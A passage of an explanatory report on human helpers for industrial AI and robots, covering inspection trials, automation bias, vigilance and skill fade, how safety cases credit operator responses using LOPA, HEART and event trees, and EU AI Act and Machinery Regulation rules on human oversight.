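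That improvement amounts to only a few boards. The percentages imply that the AI made about five mistakes on the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. Workers with heatmaps also missed about two defects each on average, but they rejected fewer than one good board. Their advantage over the AI was therefore almost entirely in avoiding waste, rather than in catching more defects, which would matter more for safety.

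The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI helped the workers. The workers also saw every board, whereas helpers often see only the ones the machine flags. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes electronics lines where an optical inspection machine sends the boards it flags as defective to an operator and lets the rest continue. An operator who saw only the 29 boards that the Siemens AI would have flagged could have passed the three good ones, but would not have seen the two defects the AI missed.

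*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial of an AI system on a working production line at a Turkish factory. A robot photographed cooker hoods and marked possible defects, which an operator then checked. The time per hood fell from 82 seconds to 61, and operators reported significantly less mental effort. The AI was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms, such as mistaking the illuminated buttons on white hoods for defects.

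Ünal and colleagues do not report how many defects the operator and the AI found together. This is the most important missing figure, because operators looked at the hoods 82% less often than before and so were probably less likely to notice a scratch the AI missed. The omission is common. Bach and colleagues found that studies of people and AI in safety-critical industries most often measure users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

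### Automation bias and neutral questions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or framing without checking it enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found it and four did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on realistic tasks. Many of the other studies used online workers, who knew little about the task and had a reason to finish quickly.

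Even experts often accept an AI's wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-ray images. The radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw a heatmap, compared with 57.7% when they saw only the score. The factory workers had overruled 96.9% with a heatmap. A faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous even after a heatmap points to it, whereas a missing component is easy to confirm.

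Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong was not statistically significant, so people mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions.

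A neutral question can reduce the bias. The weld station could display "What do you see on this seam?" and show the model's suspected crack only after the inspector has answered. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which questions that mentioned objects absent from a scene reduced witnesses' recall accuracy by 40% when a person asked them, but had no effect when a small robot asked them. This suggests that misleading wording does more harm when people trust its source, and factory workers may trust a machine that is usually right.

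Some evidence also supports letting people work before they see the AI's answer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI support for specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The specialists typically did not beat the AI at identifying individual events. But when they used the AI to check their own work and could see its reasons, they often beat it on the total counts that matter for diagnosis.

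*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains why it might matter whether engineers search for hazards before or after seeing an AI's list. An engineer who starts from the list spends time checking what is on it and has less left to look for what is missing. Siddique's estimate that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement. Answering independently takes longer, so it suits decisions that can wait.

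### When a second reader relaxes

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, but people may try less hard when they know someone else has already checked, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this also happens with robots. Participants searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a reliable robot had marked the defects it found. On five boards where the robot had missed a defect, people working alone found 4.2 defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

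Both groups took their time and inspected almost the whole surface of each board. People working after the robot may therefore have looked at the defects without paying enough attention to notice them, and tracking where an inspector looks would not reveal this.

The second reader was still useful. If a robot misses 10% of defects and a person finds 84% of those, the rate for people working alone, 1.6% of all defects escape. If the person finds only 66%, 3.4% escape. Engineers who assumed that the person worked as well with the robot as alone would underestimate the escaped defects by about half.

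*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier studies in which people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and some worked harder to compensate for a poor one. Loafing may therefore increase as machines improve. Hiding the machine's result could help, since the inspector would have no marks to rely on, but would then have to inspect the whole board again.

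### Rare defects and long shifts

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched cluttered images for tools, as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. After many images without a target, people give up searching sooner and become more reluctant to report one.

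Help requests partly avoid this problem because the machine selects doubtful cases. On a line where 1% of seams are defective, perhaps 10% of those the station sends to the inspector are defective. The problem is worse in random checks of seams that the model has passed, where perhaps one in 1,000 is defective. These checks are the main way to find the model's confident mistakes, but people are bad at finding defects this rare.

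Adding test cases with known defects makes defects less rare for the person checking. Airport screening software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and notifying the screener afterwards. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep detecting targets when they became rare again.

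Seeded cases also provide the human error rate used in the rule for asking. If an inspector misses 25 of 100 seeded defects, the true miss rate for such defects is probably between 17% and 34%. The seeded defects have to be about as hard to find as real ones. If they are too obvious, the inspector will learn to find them but keep missing the real ones.

Attention also declines over time when little happens. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Half-hour breaks between half-hour sessions prevented the decline.

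This matters more for a person who watches a machine than for one who answers its requests, because the helper knows to pay attention when a request arrives. Remote staff who handle many requests may instead have too much work. Rotating people between requests, random checks and other work could help with both problems, as long as nobody switches in the middle of a case.

### Interruptions and fading skills

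A request for help can cause mistakes in the task it interrupts. For example, a worker who stops tightening bolts to answer a robot's question may return to the wrong bolt. Erik Altmann and colleagues tested short interruptions in 2014 on people who had to remember their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors immediately afterwards, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it.

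The worker also lacks context about the machine's situation. A short replay before the question would show how the situation arose, and a note of the worker's last completed step would help them resume their own task. Altmann's experiment did not test these remedies. Holding non-urgent questions until the worker finishes a step would avoid some interruptions but make the machine wait longer.

Skill fades more slowly, and the loss is harder to notice. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over in the most difficult situations, which require more skill, after losing the routine work that maintained it.

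Learning from corrections makes this worse. Suppose a robot sends a worker 300 requests per week, and an update removes 90% of them. The remaining 30 are the ones the robot could not learn to handle, and a particular kind of fault may appear only once a year. The worker's accuracy on those cases may fall even though the robot has improved.

Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that, for a remote driver, practising steering is less important than practising working out what has gone wrong.

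Bainbridge proposed that operators get regular practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short period each shift or by using a simulator. A simulator is safer for practicing rare emergencies, but designers can include only faults they have thought of. People can also practice on recorded help requests, since the correct answers are often known later.

### What a person adds as models improve

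The more accurate the AI is, the less room a person has to improve the result. In the earlier example, the AI was right 95% of the time and the person 80%. If the AI improves to 99%, the left side of the condition rises from 4.75 to almost 25. A person who ignores 60% of the AI's wrong advice could then ignore at most 2.4% of its correct advice without making the result worse. Few people are likely to be that selective when they see the same data as the AI.

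People may still be able to help as models improve if they have information or senses that the machine lacks. Suppose an inspection station's model makes 100 mistakes on a batch of seams, and 40 of them are missed cracks that are visible only from an angle the camera does not cover. A better model might reduce the other 60 mistakes to six, but it could not find the 40 cracks because they do not appear in its images. An inspector who tilts the parts and finds 75% of those cracks would still prevent 30 mistakes.

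Tang and colleagues' tests of planning agents provide some support for this. The agents planned much better with facts that only the operator knew, which better reasoning could not have replaced. Some electronics factories also rely on better views of the product. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a line where one operator checks the connections that a machine has flagged, and another examines the rejected ones under a microscope and can label a part "false scrap", meaning that it has no defect.

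People can also improve an AI's accuracy without having extra information. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, people saw the same photographs as the AI and still raised its accuracy by ten percentage points. But the AI was an image classifier from 2016, and people could correct more than half of its mistakes. In the more recent test by Xu and colleagues, people and the model again had the same material, and the gain was only 0.4 points. A smaller gain is what one would expect from better models, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not prove that better models caused the decline.

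This matters for driverless cars, because a remote agent sees the road through the car's own cameras. The agent mainly contributes judgement, which could be wrong, as in Austin, and a better model might eventually replace it. A worker beside a machine can get information the machine lacks by walking around it, feeling whether a bearing is hot or asking a colleague what changed overnight. More cameras and sensors can reduce that advantage too, though asking a person may be cheaper than installing a sensor for a rare problem.

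A machine that lacks information may also fail to request it. For example, a cracked seam looks sound if the camera cannot see the crack. A rule outside the model then has to trigger the request, such as one that sends every seam from a worn welding head to the inspector.

A factory could measure how much the extra information contributes by having the same parts judged by the machine alone, by inspectors who see only the machine's images, and by inspectors who can handle the parts. If the inspectors who handle the parts find defects that the others miss, a better model trained on the same images is unlikely to replace them. If both groups of inspectors find the same defects, they are contributing judgement, and the factory should repeat the test after each major model update.

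## Counting human help in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Measuring how often human helpers are right does not settle whether the system is safe enough. If the argument relies on a person's answers, engineers have to decide how much risk reduction to claim for those answers. The chemical industry has faced a similar decision for decades, because plant operators respond to alarms.

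### Where an answer fits in ISO 12100

Suppose a mobile robot carries parts through a factory. Following the three steps of ISO 12100, its designers make it lighter and slower, add a laser scanner that stops it when someone is in its path, and tell the factory about the remaining risk. The standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), lists training, supervision and safe working procedures as measures for the machine's user, not its designer.

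A draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), forbids designers to rely on training, experience or ability instead of safer design or safeguards where these are practicable. Designers must also allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on people's skill. The draft puts safer design first because features built into a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

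None of ISO's three steps for reducing risk is specifically for a person's answer to a help request. The nearest equivalent is the emergency stop, which also depends on a person noticing danger and acting. ISO classes it as a complementary measure, used alongside the three steps. But a wrong answer can set a machine moving towards someone, whereas pressing a stop button by mistake usually just halts it.

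The draft also treats a video system as a safety function if people use it to reduce the risk from a remotely controlled machine, so its camera, network and screen must be proven reliable. Once someone at the machine has selected local control, remote control cannot override it.

These rules may still change. According to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), the first two drafts received negative votes. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists another draft, dated July 2026, with comments due by 14 September. The 2010 edition applies until ISO publishes a new one.

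### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. The robot's scanner, for example, must detect a person and stop the wheels. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two measures of how reliable such a function is. Engineers use the probability that it fails when needed if it is needed at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often.

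The standard IEC 61508 groups these rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For rarely needed functions, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, SIL 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. If a function needs a person to act, HSE treats that person as part of the safety system, and the person's errors count towards its failure probability.

### How chemical plants credit an operator

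Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will get past every safeguard. They multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the failure probability of each layer. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) gives an example in which a reactor loses its cooling water once every two years:

0.5 per year × 0.01 (process design) × 0.2 (operator) × 0.07 (relief valve) × 0.3 (ignition) = 0.000021 fires per year

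That is one fire in about 48,000 years. If the engineers claimed no risk reduction for the operator, the estimate would be one in about 9,500 years. Engineers call the risk reduction they claim for a layer "credit", and here they give the operator fivefold credit.

Published figures for operators are similar, although the conditions differ:

| Guidance | Conditions | Chance that the operator fails |
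|---|---|---|
| HSE | Well-designed system | 1 in 10 |
| HSE | Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, plus monitoring | 1 in 100 at best |
| exida | Clear signs of danger, training, constant monitoring and over 20 minutes to act | 1 in 10 |
| exida | The same, plus drills until the response is automatic | 1 in 100, which plants rarely achieve |
| exida | Conditions not met | No credit |

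A safety case can usually claim that an alarm with an operator reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, according to HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Any larger claim makes the whole arrangement a safety instrumented system, which must meet the stricter standard BS EN 61511.

Companies vary more than the guidance does in how much credit they give alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give none and others allow a hundredfold risk reduction. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), one reason for giving no credit is that error rates at a particular site are hard to measure.

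The most detailed conditions come from the Process Safety Leadership Group, formed after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, England, in 2005. Its report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve that the operator closes. For full credit, each of these must be separate from the equipment whose failure caused the danger and from the other layers of protection. An operator must always be present, and the response must be written down and well practised.

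The operator also needs time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. In one of the report's examples, a tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres per hour, and the operator has five minutes to respond. In that time 100 cubic metres flow in and the level rises 20 centimetres, so the alarm has to sound at least that far below the level that triggers an automatic shut-off. The shut-off needs only two minutes, in which the level rises 8 centimetres. The group warns engineers to allow for inexperienced operators, and for experienced ones who have never seen that alarm.

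Many help requests would fail these conditions. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that the regulator refuses credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. Both reasons apply to a remote agent who looks through a robot's cameras and serves 20 robots.

### Estimating human error

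Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make a particular mistake. One method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. It starts with a typical error probability for the kind of task, such as 2% for a routine, well-practised, rapid task that needs little skill, or 16% for a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill.

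The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that cause errors. Each has a maximum effect, such as 11 for a shortage of time and 10 for information that is hard to distinguish from noise. The analyst judges what proportion of this effect applies:

error probability = typical probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1] × … for each condition

Suppose a robot operator does a routine task but is short of time, and the analyst rates the shortage at 0.2. The error probability is multiplied by 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so it rises from 2% to 6%. If glare also obscures the image, and the analyst rates this at 0.5, the probability is multiplied again by 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 and reaches 33%.

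The proportions are judgements, so two analysts can get very different results. Rating the time pressure at 0.4 instead of 0.2 would raise the final figure from 33% to 55%. HSE warns that HEART must be applied by experts and is subject to user error. Chambers says the regulator likes to see HEART combined with a study of how operators actually do the task, since engineers working only from their desks often make wrong assumptions.

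### An event tree for a mobile robot

An event tree follows each way a situation can develop and multiplies the probabilities along the branches. The figures here are illustrative. The factory robot meets 1,000 doubtful situations a year, such as a sheet of plastic that might hide a crouching worker. It recognises 95% of them as doubtful and asks an operator. When it fails to recognise one, it acts dangerously 20% of the time. The operator answers 2% of requests wrongly, and each wrong answer leads to a dangerous action.

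| Branch | Situations | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not ask | 50 | 10 |
| The robot asks and gets a wrong answer | 19 | 19 |
| The robot asks and gets a right answer | 931 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 |

Without help, the robot would act dangerously 200 times, assuming that the 20% applies to all 1,000 situations. Changing one or two figures at a time shows what matters most:

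| Arrangement | Dangerous actions per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 200 | – |
| Help as above | 29 | 6.9-fold |
| The robot recognises 99% of doubtful situations | 22 | 9.2-fold |
| An independent check catches 80% of wrong answers | 14 | 14-fold |
| Both improvements | 6 | 34-fold |
| Neither improvement, and the operator is wrong 10% of the time | 105 | 1.9-fold |
| Neither improvement, and the operator is wrong 33% of the time | 324 | None: the risk rises |

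The check helps more than better recognition because wrong answers cause 19 of the 29 dangerous actions. Better recognition also produces more requests, and therefore slightly more wrong answers.

Process industry credit for responding to alarms does not carry over directly to help requests. An operator who fails one time in ten would get credit for a tenfold reduction in danger when responding to alarms, but reduces the danger by less than half when answering the robot's requests. If nobody responds to an alarm, the danger continues, so a 90% response rate removes 90% of it. The robot, however, would have acted safely in 80% of the doubtful situations without help. If the operator is wrong more than 20% of the time, the factory would be safer if the robot never asked.

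In a LOPA, a wrong answer would count as a cause of danger, not as a failed layer of protection. The Process Safety Leadership Group calculates how often such causes occur by multiplying the number of times people do a task by their probability of error. For the robot, that gives 950 × 0.02 = 19 wrong answers a year. The operator cannot also count as protection against those mistakes, because the protection has to be independent of the cause.

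Even 29 dangerous actions a year are far too many for a safety function. If the robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, it acts dangerously once every 138 hours. For functions in frequent use, SIL 1, the lowest level, allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The scanner and the robot's low speed must therefore protect people even when the operator is wrong.

### Where the sum fails

The tree is reliable only if engineers measure its figures under realistic conditions. The 2% may come from a test with clear images, although the robot mostly asks about unclear ones. The 20% may come from ordinary doubtful situations, although the robot may act dangerously more often in those it fails to recognise as doubtful. If it does so in half of them, the total rises from 29 to 44.

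A single cause can make the robot and the operator fail together when they would otherwise fail independently. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in 100 of the 1,000 situations. In these, the robot recognises its doubt only 70% of the time, and the operator, who sees the same washed-out image, is wrong 30% of the time. With the other 900 situations unchanged, the total is 53 dangerous actions, about half of them from the 100 situations with glare.

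In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) vary lighting and other conditions in simulation to find when a robot fails to keep its distance from people. They suggest a lighting range of 100 to 10,000 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to full daylight. Testing the operator's answers over the same range would show whether the operator and the robot fail in the same light.

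Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built around a lathe and a robot, that combines cameras with radio tags in workers' clothing. Glare that impairs a camera does not affect a radio tag, though a worker may forget to wear the tag.

The check on the operator's answers can also fail for the same reason as the answer. If the robot asks "Is this only plastic?", it suggests an answer to both the operator and the checker. The Process Safety Leadership Group describes four levels of dependence between a person and a checker but gives no probabilities, because it wants a specialist to determine them for each case. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, a US nuclear industry guide to which the group refers, has formulas for them. If *N* is the chance that an independent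 check misses an error, the chance is (1 + 19*N*)/20 at low dependence, (1 + 6*N*)/7 at moderate dependence and (1 + *N*)/2 at high dependence. For the robot, *N* is 20%:

| Dependence | Possible arrangement | Wrong answers missed | Dangerous actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As assumed in the event tree | 20% | 14 |
| Low | A colleague walks to the aisle and looks | 24% | 15 |
| Moderate | A colleague sees the same image with a neutral question | 31% | 16 |
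| High | A colleague sees the same image and the same leading question | 60% | 21 |
| Complete | A colleague simply confirms the first answer | 100% | 29 |

The group also points out that the operator may take less care because someone else will check the answer. If engineers cannot justify a figure for the check, the group advises them to claim nothing for it.

Heavy load, when many robots need help at once, has a similar effect. If a quarter of the requests arrive during surges, when the operator's error rate is 6% instead of 2%, the average error rate rises to 3% and the total to about 39 dangerous actions. Surges may also coincide with danger. For example, a power cut that dims the factory lights could cause more requests, worse images and more hazards in the aisles at the same time.

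### What current standards accept

The 2025 editions of ISO 10218, ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, incorporate guidance for robots that share a workspace with people, which was previously a separate document. The main protections are automatic. The robot stops when someone enters its area, keeps a safe distance, or limits its speed and force so that contact does not injure anyone.

Standards accept human control in special cases, such as teaching a robot with its guard open. In these cases, the draft of ISO 12100 allows dangerous parts to move only while a person continuously operates a control, and only under reduced risk, for example at low speed. A help request can follow the same principle if the robot stays still until a person answers and then moves slowly.

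The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, a driving automation standard, defines remote assistance but sets no required failure rate for remote helpers. At the two highest levels of automation, the vehicle must be able to reach its fallback state without relying on a person to respond.

Safety functions that use AI are harder to certify. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that developers build AI with very different methods from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments that it is safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) divides AI into systems that can meet existing functional safety standards, systems that need additional measures, and systems for which no suitable measures are yet known. The draft of ISO 12100 refers to this technical report and adds unintended changes in an AI's behaviour to the possible causes of malfunction.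 The draft also requires manufacturers to validate remote software updates that can affect safety, which would include an update that changes when a robot asks for help.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to have AI add protection without replacing existing safeguards. In the prototype by Di Paco and colleagues, the AI module can stop the machines, but the lathe's conventional safety controller remains in place. If the AI's signal fails or its two output channels disagree, production stops. Human help could have the same role if the operator could only stop the robot or keep it waiting, because the operator could not then send it towards someone.

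### An added layer or an excuse for poor design

The argument for giving people credit is that they catch problems early and sometimes see what sensors miss. exida describes the operator as one of the first layers of protection, which reduces how often the automatic safety system has to act and therefore how many opportunities it has to fail. Refusing all credit could also give companies less reason to spend on training and well-designed alarms.

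The opposing argument is that crediting an operator in a safety case costs less than installing a safeguard. Di Paco and colleagues write that companies often rely only on warnings or instructions to manage the risks of troubleshooting, maintenance and tampering with guards. Chambers warns that focusing on a numerical estimate of human error can distract engineers from finding barriers against it. He notes that before the Buncefield explosion, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risk. Afterwards, sites kept the operators and added an automatic final layer of protection.

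The event tree supports this order. If a lower speed and a soft bumper made three-quarters of the robot's dangerous actions harmless, the 200 dangerous actions without help would fall to 50, and the 29 with help would fall to about seven. The design change works on every branch, including the 50 situations in which the robot does not ask for help, whereas the operator can affect only those in which it does. A person is therefore most valuable as an addition to a design that is already tolerably safe, and engineers should check that it is by calculating the risk with no credit for the person.

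### Evidence for the safety case

If the safety case does claim credit, each figure in the event tree needs evidence from the factory where the robot works:

| Evidence | What engineers record | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Each request, the image and question shown, the answer and the robot's action | The number of doubtful situations and the workload |
| Answer audits | A random sample of answers, judged by someone with a better view | The 2% error rate |
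| Response times | The average and the slowest, especially during surges | The claim that answers arrive before waiting becomes dangerous |
| Drills | Staged hazards, glare, lost connections and many requests at once | Performance in rare emergencies |

Audits are practical because the robot sends 950 requests a year. If 149 randomly chosen answers contain no mistake, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If they find even one mistake, they need a larger sample.

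The request log cannot support the 95% recognition rate, because it contains only the situations in which the robot asked for help. If the robot also handles 100,000 ordinary situations a year, the 50 that it wrongly treated as ordinary would be about one in 2,000 of those it handled alone, so even 1,000 random checks would probably find none. Engineers can get better evidence from staged tests, in which they place doubtful objects on the robot's route and see whether it asks for help. If it asks in all 59 varied tests, they can be 95% confident that it recognises at least 95% of situations like those.

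Claims above tenfold are also hard to support with drills. Showing that operators fail in fewer than one emergency in ten takes 29 drills without a failure, or about seven months at one per week. Showing fewer than one in a hundred takes 299, or almost six years, by which time the staff and the software will have changed. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) also considers expert judgement based on how often operators practise troubleshooting. Such judgement is quicker, but it is weaker evidence for a kind of robot that nobody has operated for long.

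Chambers points out that it is hard to establish whether operators keep performing as well as engineers first estimated. HSE recommends regular monitoring of alarm rates, response times, workload and operators' own views of the system. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) proposes feeding evidence from simulated runs back into the risk model, and a factory could do the same with its logs and audits. It should repeat the calculation after a software update or a change in lighting or the number of robots per operator. The safety case should also state in advance what happens if a figure no longer holds. For example, if audits show that the error rate has risen above 2%, the robots could drive more slowly and avoid busy aisles until the factory has found the cause.

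## What laws and ethical guidelines ask of the people in the loop

Legislators regulate what operators must be able to see and do, who must train them, and whom the company must inform. A factory can therefore break the law even if it has good evidence that its operators answer a robot's questions correctly. In the EU, most of these rules are in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk requirements were due to start.

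Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for sensitive uses such as managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and this exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will therefore matter for software that learns from its helpers' answers.

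### Which industrial systems are high-risk

*High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if an EU law listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act requires an independent assessment before sale. The second is AI for the purposes listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and the management of workers.

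The 2026 amendment clarified that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, efficiency or convenience does not qualify. A weld station that inspects coat racks would therefore probably not be high-risk. A station that inspects brake pedals could endanger drivers if it failed, but it would be high-risk only if it also belonged to a product that needs an independent assessment under one of the listed laws.

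The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test in the Commission's draft guidelines is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm. A model that detects dangerous pressure in a city's gas network would probably qualify. A similar model in a chemical plant would not qualify by this route, because Annex III does not list chemical production.

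Software used to manage workers can also be high-risk. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor their performance. A factory program that allocates shifts using attendance records, skills and past performance, and sends doubtful cases to a supervisor, is therefore high-risk although it controls no machinery. The Act, as reproduced in *CHAPTER III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A program that formats a rota written by a manager could qualify for this exception, but one that allocates most shifts itself could not.

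The same rule could apply to software that distributes help requests among remote workers. If the software assigns requests based on workers' past speed and accuracy, it may be high-risk even when the machines that send the requests are not.

### The overseer's abilities and the employer's duties

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the shift software:

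| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for shift allocation |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it has no record of informal swaps, and see all the shifts it allocates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Get regular reminders that a high score can be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that "82% available" is a prediction from past attendance and not the worker's consent |
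| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Give a shift to someone else, including one already allocated |
| Intervene or stop it in a safe state | Freeze the software and return to the last valid rota, so that no essential post is empty |

In Baum and Laux's terms, these abilities make the person a switch, who can change or halt a process that otherwise continues. Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The shift software may therefore allocate hundreds of shifts without prior approval, as long as a person can effectively oversee and reverse the allocations.

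These abilities are of little use if nobody has the time or power to exercise them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Formal authority may not be enough in practice. A supervisor who can override a shift with one click but has to defend every override to the production manager will probably accept some bad allocations to avoid an argument.

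The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, such as attendance records, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system until the risk is resolved. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

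Neither article sets requirements for people who only answer the system's questions. A more general rule on AI literacy covers them, and it already applies to AI systems of every risk level. Companies must take measures to help staff who operate or use AI understand it, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course on how the weld station calculates its confidence might therefore be enough, even if some inspectors did not understand it.

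Regulators still have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For software that assigns shifts, a checklist can confirm that there is an override button, while experimenters could insert unfair allocations into the rota and count how many the supervisor finds and reverses. Companies have a reason to prefer the checklist because it is cheaper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume it is enough.

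### Machinery and its supervisors

An AI safety component in a factory robot could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

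Article 26 is missing from that list. Manufacturers will have to design robots that people can oversee, but the amendment does not require the Commission to make factories appoint overseers with suitable training and authority. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law, including training people to use machines safely, but those duties were not written for a person who has to recognise when an AI model is wrong.

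The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) writes that most of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and that machinery placed on the EU market earlier must comply with the 2006 directive. If the Commission's additions apply only from the final date, the Regulation will be in effect for about 18 months without them, but it already contains its own rules for machines that change their behaviour and for autonomous mobile machines.

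The Regulation calls the first kind "self-evolving". A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need an independent assessment, including safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. If a robot learns from operators when to ask for help, but a conventional laser scanner stops it near people regardless of what it has learned, the learned part performs no safety function. If the robot instead relies on a learned model to detect a crouching worker, the model performs a safety function, and the manufacturer cannot certify it without an independent assessment.

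It is less clear how much learning makes a component self-evolving. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume. A model that the manufacturer freezes before sale may therefore still need the assessment, even though it does not continue to learn in the factory.

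The manufacturer must consider how the machine may behave after sale as it becomes more autonomous. Under the Regulation's safety requirements, a machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Systems that perform safety functions must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A policy that learns from human takeovers could meet the requirement on task and movement space if a separate controller limits where the arm can go.

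A person can remotely supervise autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. CEMA, which represents European makers of agricultural machinery, says the machine must send this person information and alerts. The Regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The supervisory function must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and the machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

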